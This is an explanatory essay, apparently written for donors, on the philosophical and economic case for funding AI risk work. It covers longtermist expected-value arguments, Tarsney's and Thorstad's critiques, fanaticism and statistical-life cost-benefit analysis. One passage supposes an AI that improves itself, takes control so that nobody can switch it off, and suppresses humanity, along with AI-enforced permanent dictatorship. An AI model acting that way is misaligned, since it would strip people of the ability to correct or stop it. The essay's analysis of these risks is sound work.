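# The case for funding work on AI risk: from the long-run stakes to concrete research programmes

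## The argument for funding AI risk work, step by step

AI risk work aims to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field test AI models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside them, train new researchers and draft rules for the companies that build them. Some philosophers and philanthropic funders think funding this work does an unusually large amount of good, although nobody can yet show that the field's methods will succeed.

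AI risk work is usually compared with bednets, and one funder has recently paid for both. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026), a grantmaker that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finance through their foundation, announced its largest grant ever, $212 million for insecticide-treated bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The charity evaluator GiveWell is contributing another $64 million. GiveWell estimates in *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) that the combined $276 million will avert about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death averted, excluding what the Global Fund, an international health funder, pays towards delivery.

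The 67,000 figure is a forecast, since the nets will be distributed between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell acknowledges that such a large grant might lead other funders to cut theirs, and its estimates of cost-effectiveness differ nearly fourfold between the 25th and 75th percentiles. But the forecast does have measurements behind it. Cochrane, a network of medical reviewers, estimates from randomised controlled trials that treated nets reduce child mortality by 17%. Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018), in *Insecticide‐treated nets for preventing malaria*, re-examined the evidence because mosquitoes had become more resistant to the insecticide. The new grant also includes $9 million for surveyors to check whether the nets reach households, hang properly and stay usable.

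The same funder, Coefficient Giving, has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as the funder's largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is base funding and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The researchers hope to make faster progress on getting AI systems to reliably follow their designers' intentions, or else to find out why that is hard. Proof that it is hard would count as a success, but nobody could say how many deaths it had averted. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), the best-known philosophical defence of such spending, says there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

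### The terms

Funders compare a long shot with a safer bet by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The total is the *expected value*. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The same calculation applies to disasters. Suppose a dam above a town of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of bursting and killing everyone, and a repair would cut the chance to 0.9%. The repair saves ten lives in expectation, even though the dam would most probably have held without it.

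*Longtermism* is the view that making the far future go well should be a major concern today. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now. A longtermist would save the two. *Strong longtermism* holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. On that view, the main question about the Congolese bednets is what difference they make, if any, after 2126.

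An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of the value the future could hold. A dictator could cause one without killing everybody, by using AI to keep his regime in power for as long as civilisation lasts. A war that killed half of humanity would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors were able to rebuild.

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Dewey (2017) gave the example of systems that automate science and technology development in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He was then running this area of grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy). *Alignment* is the task of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, including when the systems are more capable than the designers. Dewey illustrated a small alignment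 failure with a picture of a panda. Engineers had trained a system to label images as people would, but someone could craft an image that any person would recognise and the system would mislabel. He added that such fragility is only part of the problem.

Many of these funders choose between causes by applying three criteria developed in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the most effective ways to help others. Malaria in the Congo illustrates each criterion.

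- *Importance* is the size of the problem: GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of Congolese children die before the age of five, and that malaria contributes to about 56% of those deaths.
- *Tractability* is how much of the problem additional money or labour would solve: about $6 pays for one more net to reach a household, and nets demonstrably save children.
- *Neglectedness* is how little money and labour the problem receives relative to its size: without the grant, by GiveWell's reckoning, roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have gone without a mass campaign between 2027 and 2029.

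A cause has to do reasonably well on importance, neglectedness and tractability to be worth funding. The eventual death of the Sun, for example, is important and almost entirely neglected, but there is no useful work on it to fund.

*The Long-Term Future*, an introductory profile for donors, argues that the future could be enormously good or bad, that people today can probably affect it, and that few try to. Dewey made the same kind of case for AI in 2017. He judged the field still highly neglected and thought it looked more tractable than it had a year earlier, because AI researchers had proved easier to interest in the problem than expected. Their interest was good evidence that a funder could find people to pay, but much weaker evidence that their work would make AI safer.

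### Five premises and a conclusion

The full argument for paying for AI risk work has five premises.

1. An enormous amount of value is at stake in how the future goes.
2. Advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of destroying that value.
3. Work aimed at AI changes that chance more per dollar than general improvement of society does.
4. Identifiable programmes do such work, and their expected effect is good.
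5. Additional money still buys more of it.

Therefore funders should pay for these programmes now.

Much of the philosophical literature stops well short of that conclusion. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), a doctoral dissertation that many later writers build on, argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great. It adds that some actions would change the course of that future by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and Beckstead counts even an expected improvement of one part in a million. It concludes that, from a global perspective, what matters most is doing what is best for that long-run course. These steps don't involve AI, so a donor could accept them all and still not know which work to fund. Beckstead also said he did not have great confidence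 in the thesis and did not think others should, but he wanted people to take it more seriously than they did.

The five premises are multiplied together, as in the dam example. The value at stake (premise 1) corresponds to the people in the town. The risk from AI (premise 2) corresponds to the 1%, which is the most risk any repair could remove. The remaining premises concern whether the repair is a better use of the money than, say, making the town richer and better run, whether a competent crew exists, and whether that crew could use more money.

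A crew that accomplishes nothing does no good however large the stakes are, and a crew that makes a burst more likely does more harm when the stakes are larger. Workers who raised the chance of a burst from 1% to 1.1% would cause ten deaths in expectation in a town of 10,000, and a hundred in a town of 100,000. The condition in premise 4 that "their expected effect is good" therefore matters as much as the size of the future.

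A grant meant to make AI safer may also speed up the development of more capable AI. In 2017 Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that stressed safety. Dewey said at the time that he had high hopes for the partnership, in which the funder's staff would work closely with the laboratory. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna now describes immense competitive pressure to make AI more capable as fast as possible, and OpenAI is one of the competitors. The grant may have given people who cared about safety some influence at a company that would have grown anyway, or it may have helped OpenAI become a competitor. We can't be sure, because we can't observe what would have happened without the grant.

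Premise 3 is a comparison, so someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still reject the premise. Beckstead distinguished targeted attempts to shape the future, such as stopping an asteroid, from broad ones, such as better education for talented young people, and he thought nobody knew where the best opportunities lay between the two. Targeted work can also have goals other than preventing catastrophe. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues for work that would greatly improve the futures in which humanity survives. A donor persuaded by that argument might agree about the stakes and the danger but give the next dollar to something other than AI risk.

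Premise 5 is about what one more dollar would do, which can differ greatly from what the average dollar did. Asteroid defence is a good example because its costs are known. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million, and astronomers had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across and searched more than 99% of the sky for those at least ten kilometres across. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that finding any remaining large asteroids would cost up to another $1.2 billion. A donor who judged asteroid detection by its past results would therefore greatly overestimate what the next contribution would achieve.

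The same authors call neglectedness crucial to their argument. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. When they wrote, only one major foundation had AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. The Resolution grant alone is more than five times that amount, so the 2021 figure is not enough to determine what funding can achieve today.

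The word "now" in the conclusion needs separate support. Greaves and MacAskill note that someone unsure about every existing project could pay for research into which projects work, or invest the money and wait. They count this as a strength of their case, because the far future could still deserve the money even if no current programme did. But it complicates the case for funding current programmes, since the same concern for the future also supports research and saving. Greaves and colleagues imagine a fund that would pay out when a good chance to shape the long run arose, and they name the period before the widespread deployment of advanced AI as such a chance. Someone who thinks that period has begun has little reason to keep saving.

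### Who can judge which premise

Philosophers and forecasters have done most of the work on the stakes and on the probability of catastrophe, using ethical theory, estimates of how long humanity might last, surveys of experts, and arguments about how powerful AI systems would behave. People who know research and grantmaking are better placed than philosophers to judge whether a programme helps and whether it can use more money. They need to know whether a laboratory can hire the people it has budgeted for, whether engineers at AI companies use the methods that outsiders publish, and what a grantee could do with a second year's funding that it could not do with the first. Comparing work on AI with broad social improvement requires both kinds of knowledge, so perhaps neither group can settle the comparison alone.

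Support for the different steps of the argument can be uneven. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, discuss the size of the future over several pages, with references to astronomy and demography, but they give a single sentence to their own estimate of what $1 billion of careful spending on AI would achieve.

People can therefore agree about a grant and disagree about nearly everything behind it. A convinced longtermist might fund no alignment research, either because they think present work is hopeless or because they fear it speeds up the race by making AI more useful. Governments with no declared interest in the far future do fund it. In February 2026 British ministers announced that over £27 million was available for alignment research, to support some 60 projects. The reasons they gave in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international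 coalition to safeguard AI development* were mostly public trust, productivity, faster medical scans and new jobs, though they also warned that increasingly powerful models could become hard to control. Tuna also makes a practical case, comparing AI to nuclear power. She says early accidents led to crushing regulation that set nuclear power back decades in the United States, and that thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented both the accidents and the crushing regulation.

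### Where the argument came from

The fear of losing control to machines is much older than the case for funding work to prevent it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that we should at some stage expect machines to take control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how machines could come to surpass us. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one. Good nevertheless thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. The argument from the size of the future came separately. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who wants the greatest total welfare should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space, and ten years later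 Beckstead reached a similar priority from broader assumptions. Open Philanthropy's staff attended a conference on AI risk in 2015 and wrote up their early findings in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which covered the problem, what a philanthropist could do and who else was working on it. They found few others. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, and two small institutes had budgets of about $1 million a year each. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published its case for making the cause a priority. A year later, Dewey described its plan to build up the fields of alignment and AI strategy, partly because staff could at least measure whether a field was growing, while they had hardly any way to find out whether they were improving the long-run future.

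## What is at stake over the very long run

Written history goes back about 5,000 years. Estimates of how long the average mammal species lasts range from half a million to six million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for roughly another billion. If humanity survives for even a small part of that time, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after us. These figures are the starting point for the argument's first premise, that the stakes are enormous.

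Greaves and MacAskill use them to argue that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count the far future as starting about a century from now. These decisions are how a society or a philanthropist should spend money when any cause is open to them, and how a graduate should choose a career. Greaves and MacAskill first defend their claim as one about which options are better. They then argue that people ought to choose options that are close to the best for the far future, because the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and doing so breaks no serious moral rule. They do not extend this argument to choices that would break such a rule, and they deny that good long-run results would have justified the guillotine.

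To make their case, they need only one option that beats the best known way of helping people soon. Their benchmark is distributing bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. That is close to what GiveWell now expects in the Congo. They admit that a more speculative project might help the living more cheaply, and they leave out farm animals to avoid comparing species. But finding one winning option doesn't settle how much money it should get. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

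### How many people are still to come

Nobody can predict the population of the year 50,000, but the argument depends only on the expected number of future lives, which is dominated by scenarios with very many people. Suppose there are ten billion lives in each century for a million years, or 100 trillion in all. Adding a 50% chance of no future people halves the expected number, while adding instead a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years raises the original figure to about 100 times its size.

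The futures with the most lives involve leaving the Earth or creating conscious computers. Greaves and MacAskill know of no scientific obstacle to either, so they think it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen. They borrow rough figures for how many lives each future could hold: 10²⁷ if biological humans settle the Solar System, 10³⁶ if they spread across the Milky Way, and 10⁴⁵ if digital minds do. Because these numbers are so large, they use three estimates in the rest of their argument and invite readers to substitute their own.

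- The *main estimate* is 10²⁴ future lives, a trillion trillion. They think any reasonable estimate must be at least this high.
- The *low estimate* is 10¹⁸. A person would arrive at it by giving settlement of the Solar System a one-in-a-billion chance and anything bigger no chance at all.
- The *restricted estimate* is 10¹⁴, the 100 trillion lives of a humanity that stays on Earth for a million years and never creates digital minds.

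A reader who finds starships and conscious software absurd can still accept the restricted estimate. But the estimate is large, because it assumes that humanity will last another million years on average.

### States that last

A big future gives a donor a reason to act only if something she does now will still matter then. Most actions probably won't. A tax reform changes people's lives for some decades, but after that other events have far more influence than the reform. Greaves and MacAskill call this general worry the washing-out hypothesis and agree that it is true of many decisions.

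They look for exceptions in *persistent states*, conditions we should expect to last extremely long once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time. A light push can determine which valley a ball on a ridge rolls into, but the same push won't get the ball out once it has reached the bottom. Similarly, if the world may soon settle into one of two persistent states, one much better than the other, a small change in the odds has an effect that lasts as long as the states do.

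Advanced AI could bring the world to such a ridge. In an *AI takeover*, people build a system about as capable as themselves, and it improves its own design until it is far more capable. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the system has an incentive to take control and to eliminate or permanently suppress human beings. Given its greater ability, it would probably succeed.

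In an *entrenched dictatorship*, the AI does what its owner wants, and the danger comes from the owner. An authoritarian country develops superintelligent AI well before anyone else and uses it to dominate the world. An AI police force prevents rebellions and an AI army rules out a coup. Dictators have always died eventually, but this country's dictator could hand power to an AI successor that shares his goals, either because he wrote them into it or because it learned them from watching him. The successor would not age, could copy itself as easily as we copy software, and could monitor every part of society.

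Either future could still be populated. An AI pursuing its own goals might settle the galaxy with a vast workforce of digital minds whose lives could go well or badly. The argument for preventing these futures can therefore appeal to people who reject the argument for preventing extinction. Some philosophers hold that it is good to make existing people happier but not to create more happy people, and on their view the absence of future generations wrongs nobody. Others expect the human future to contain more misery than happiness. Both groups might decline to fund work on preventing extinction, but if a huge population will exist either way, both have reason to care whether a tyrant rules it.

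The case depends on giving the welfare of future people full weight. Discounting lives by even 1% a year simply because they come later would ruin it, since a life in the year 3026 would then count for about one 21,000th of a life today. Almost all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of those who specialise in discounting, 38% rejected it too.

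### The calculation for AI

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI takes four steps.

1. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, over the coming century, at 0.1% or more.
2. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.
3. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, so the $1 billion lowers the total risk by 0.001 percentage points. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the future.
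4. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 buys a one-in-a-trillion chance of the same thing.

Multiplying that last chance by the number of future lives gives the value of $100.

| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 of AI work | Compared with bednets (0.025 lives) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
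| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 4,000 times as many |

They make similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics. On the restricted estimate of the future's size, spending $100 on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, and spending it on strengthening health systems against pandemics saves 0.02. Both are fewer than the same money would save if spent on bednets. AI is the only one of these causes that does better than bednets on every estimate, though they concede that it is also the only one without hard evidence.

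Nearly all the inputs are judgements. The authors chose 0.1% as a cautious figure, well below the median answer of 5% in a survey of AI researchers. They cite nothing for the 1%. They also assume that a small gift achieves a proportional share of what $1 billion would, and that money meant to reduce the risk does not on balance increase it. Readers who think nobody can tell whether such spending helps or harms will reject the calculation at step 2, however large they think the future will be.

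On the restricted estimate, AI work has a 4,000-fold lead over bednets, so it would still match them if $1 billion prevented one catastrophe in 400,000 instead of one in a hundred. The authors accept that their case would fail if there were 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance. Then $100 would save 0.001 lives, far fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable but accept that the point is contentious. Someone with the same evidence could defend it, and no measurement would show that person to be mistaken.

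### When later events cancel the effect

A grant that prevents a catastrophe this century would stop making a difference if another catastrophe destroyed civilisation 3,000 years later. If the grant failed to prevent the first catastrophe, another intelligent species might still evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take our place, and the failure would matter much less from then on. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calls both kinds of event *exogenous nullifying events* and uses them to measure how quickly an intervention's effects fade.

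He assumes that such events arrive at a constant rate, r per year. The chance that none has arrived after t years is then e^(−rt). If they come once every 10,000 years on average, the grant's effect has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 100,000. The grant's expected benefit is the change it makes in the chance that humanity survives, multiplied by the total value of survival over all later years, with each year weighted by e^(−rt).

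Tarsney then compares two grants of $1 million. One goes to public health in poor countries and produces 10,000 years of healthy life. The other goes to reducing existential risk. For this grant, he deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of humanity's labour over that period, so the grant would raise the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.

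Tarsney assumes that a civilisation that never leaves the Solar System produces six billion years of healthy life every year, so the grant is worth roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ r. This exceeds the 10,000 years from public health only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event in 83 million years, and few people would expect a single planet to be that stable.

Space settlement changes the answer. If settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes 300 million people per star. The existential-risk grant is then the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years. He thinks the true rate could plausibly be that low, but that this is far from obvious. Over part of the range, a tenfold fall in r makes the grant about 10,000 times as valuable.

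These thresholds depend heavily on how much the grant achieves initially. Tarsney calculates that if $1 million improved the odds by 1 in 10 billion, and the Solar System supported a hundred times as much value as today, the Earthbound threshold would rise to 0.006 a year, or one event in about 170 years. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI works out at 1 in 100 million for each $1 million. If a gain of that size lasted until Tarsney's far future begins, a thousand years from now, the threshold would also be 0.006, even without population growth. So anyone who accepts their step 2 need not worry much about washing out, even on a crowded and rather dangerous Earth, but it is a serious problem for those who think step 2 is wildly optimistic.

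Tarsney doesn't think we should settle on one rate, since nobody knows what it is. He suggests giving at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to large-scale space settlement and, if it happens, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to a rate no higher than one event in a million years. The chance that both hold is then only one in a million, but the existential-risk grant would be so valuable in that case that its expected value is about 47 times that of the public health grant. He concludes that the case survives for people willing to rely on probabilities like these, and that they should perhaps think in terms of thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

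### If the danger never falls

People who campaign against existential risk often stress how high it is. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a high risk tends to make prevention less valuable, not more, as one would expect. He develops a model that Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

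Let every century of human existence have the same value v, and let r now stand for the risk of extinction in each century. We get this century's value if we survive it, which has probability 1 − r. We get the next century's value if we survive both, with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value V of the whole future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiply both sides by (1 − r) and every term moves one place along. Subtracting the new line from the old one leaves only the first term, so rV = v(1 − r), and therefore

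V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 0.8/0.2, or four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The risk falls from r to r − fr, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century plus everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is

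fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk gains us half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to our chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth fifty centuries. Even eliminating this century's risk gains exactly one century. That is a lot of human life, but it is far below the numbers in Greaves and MacAskill's table.

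Thorstad considers several changes to the model that would make reducing risk more valuable. Future centuries might be better or more populous than ours. If a century's value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century from now is a hundred times as valuable as this one, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as this century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half times as much as this century. We might also lower the risk in every future century at once, perhaps by founding institutions that last, but a 10% cut in all of them is still worth only five-ninths as much as this century. In these models, a high risk in each century limits the value of reducing risk because humanity is unlikely to survive to the later ones.

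The same model gives a much lower estimate for AI. Assume ten billion lives per century, as in the restricted estimate, and keep the 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion prevents a catastrophe. At a constant risk of 20%, preventing one secures five centuries, or 50 billion lives. So $1 billion saves 500,000 lives in expectation, and $100 saves 0.05. This is twice the bednet figure but only 1/2,000 of Greaves and MacAskill's 100 lives. The spending might still be worthwhile, and Thorstad grants that some work on existential risk could be justified by its benefits to people alive today. But a twofold advantage over bednets is well within the error of a guess, while the 4,000-fold advantage implied by Greaves and MacAskill's figure might not be.

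Someone who believes the risk is high now can still hold that reducing it has astronomical value if they also believe it will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a *time of perils*, when a civilisation can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Thorstad compares it with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but a long life ahead if she survives. She should go to great lengths to survive the weekend. If the danger lasted for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and would do better to enjoy the time she had.

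Suppose that in the model the perilous period lasts two centuries, with a risk of 20% per century, and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. The cut is worth this much only if the risk falls both early and steeply. The same cut is worth only three centuries if the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, and 1.6 if the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century.

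Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a drop and finds none of them strong enough. Humanity might grow wiser, but he thinks the likely improvements are far too small. For instance, a world that acted as one would care about more people than any single government does, but some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people cared about by twenty at most. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. Leopold Aschenbrenner has built an economic model in which they do, but the danger in his model comes from consumption, while the people who worry most about extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but much less from a superintelligent machine, which could presumably reach those planets too.

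### Whether safe AI could end the danger

Thorstad leaves aside one further candidate, Nick Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. Thorstad says in a footnote that this raises too many questions for one paper. It is the most important candidate for a funder of AI safety, because if safe AI would go on to make the world safe, preventing an AI catastrophe secures a very long future instead of a few more centuries of danger.

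Greaves and MacAskill's description of a permanent dictatorship gives some support to the idea that AI could bring the risk of collapse close to zero. An AI that can find every rebel can also find somebody growing a lethal virus in a basement, and it can keep copies of itself where no single disaster would reach them all. If a bad AI regime could last as long as civilisation, then AI could bring the risk of collapse close to zero, and it would be odd if this were true only of bad regimes. AI could also reduce the risk sooner than wisdom or starships could, since an AI that surpasses people at science might arrive within this century.

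The regime's powers would protect it from any threat, but they would also stop anyone from correcting it if its goals were wrong. Alignment researchers mostly hope for a different outcome. Aligned systems may have many designers with conflicting intentions, though, so a free world full of obedient AI systems could still have wars and engineered plagues. Such systems would also speed up invention. Tarsney observes that the risks that most worry people now were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago, and that greater capabilities may bring new ones. Even protective inventions can add to the danger. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid-deflection technology, which someone could use to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

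The risk would also have to fall a very long way. For humanity to last the 10,000 centuries of the restricted estimate, the risk from all causes together would have to stay at about 0.01% per century. Ord puts the natural risk alone at about that level for the next century. Safe AI would therefore have to remove almost all the danger that people pose to each other, and probably reduce natural risks such as asteroids as well. It might be able to, but alignment alone wouldn't be enough. Somebody would also have to use the aligned systems to suppress every other serious danger for a million years, without becoming a dictator.

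A donor who finds this unlikely may still find it important. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that AI ends the perils after two centuries and lowers the risk to 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries to her, seventeen times what it would be worth if she were certain the risk would stay at 20%. If she instead imagines the risk falling to one in a million per century, the same 1% chance makes the cut worth about 160 centuries. Her estimate therefore depends almost entirely on an outcome she considers very unlikely, and on how safe she imagines that outcome to be.

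### Chasing tiny probabilities

Many people will suspect that this argument has gone wrong somewhere. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice. A society could spend $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or it could use the money to help many people now with near-certainty. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion would save about 250,000 people from malaria. If the society chooses AI, there is a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that those people die and the money prevents no catastrophe. Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it ranks a tiny chance of a big enough prize above any certain good, however large. Maximising expected value is such a rule, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

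Their main reply comes from work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It starts with a certainty of saving a thousand people, and then offers a trade that lowers the chance of success to 99% but raises the number saved to ten thousand. That looks like a good trade. Each further trade again multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number saved by ten. After about 2,750 trades, the chance is down to one in a trillion, and the number saved has more than 2,700 digits. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries along the chain, then the last gamble is better than the certainty of saving a thousand, and somebody who accepted every trade has become a fanatic.

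One way to avoid the conclusion is to refuse a trade somewhere along the chain, which Beckstead and Thomas call being *timid*. At that point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for even the slightest fall in the chance of winning it. They show that timidity leads to absurdly extreme caution in some cases. It can also make a choice between two options depend on matters that neither option affects, as if a doctor had to know how many happy beings live in an unreachable galaxy before deciding whom to treat. The other way out is to hold that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Thornley also cites Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) for the claim that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences, and concludes that perhaps we should be fanatics on balance.

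This is an uncomfortable argument to put to a grants committee. It shows that every available rule has unattractive consequences in some cases, and a person could reasonably decide that timidity is the least bad option. Greaves and MacAskill describe research into alternatives as embryonic, and their conclusion is tentative.

They also reply that 1 in 100,000 isn't so small. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet for that bike ride isn't considered fanatical. At their rate, the $160 million grant to Resolution would have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is higher than the risk the cyclist guards against. A donor who gives $10,000 has a chance of only one in ten billion, which has few everyday comparisons. But if she refuses for that reason, a hundred thousand donors like her will too, and together they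 will have turned down a $1 billion project that each of them might have approved as a voter. A rule against acting on tiny probabilities therefore has to specify whether it applies to the donor's probability or the group's.

Higher estimates of the danger weaken this objection. If someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and accepts that $1 billion prevents 1% of such catastrophes, she should think that spending the money has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing one. Few people would call it fanatical to act on those odds. But in Thorstad's model, high risk also shortens the expected future unless the risk later falls. A donor can escape both objections by believing that the danger is high now and will soon be very low, which brings her back to the question of what would lower it.

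Tarsney's harsher assumptions lead to much smaller numbers. He thinks the advantage of an existential-risk grant over public health could rest on assumptions with a joint probability of around 10⁻¹⁸, and that a more optimistic person might reasonably say 10⁻⁸ or more. He has also developed a rule that sometimes permits people to ignore tiny probabilities, depending on how uncertain they already are about everything their choice doesn't affect. When he applies it to a choice like this one, he finds that the existential-risk grant is probably still required, but he calls the case borderline and says other reasonable estimates could reverse the result.

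## The case that counts only people alive today

A catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would kill about eight billion people. Someone who gave no weight to future generations might therefore still want to spend a lot on preventing one, without relying on arguments about space settlement or digital minds. A few economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much such a person should want to spend, using the method governments already use for road safety and pollution.

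### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. It describes how people trade money against small changes in risk, not a sum for which any of them would agree to die.

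Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they buy and which jobs they take. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

A programme that cut every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 330,000 lives in a population of 330 million. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.3 trillion, or about a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year. The sum is so large because the programme would protect everybody at once. But the calculation assumes the 0.1-point reduction, which is the hardest number to defend in the case of AI.

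### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for pandemics) to calculate a combined risk of 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

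They propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, with up to $10 billion going to AI. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

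Five billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure at the time of the calculation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, would justify the package.

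Most of these choices are cautious. The calculation leaves out foreigners and smaller disasters, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect than 0.1. With that estimate, a standard value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Their defence of the 0.1 points is much weaker. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains the claim but gives no evidence for it. We can also learn little about AI from the package, because most of the money goes to biosecurity, and they argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19.

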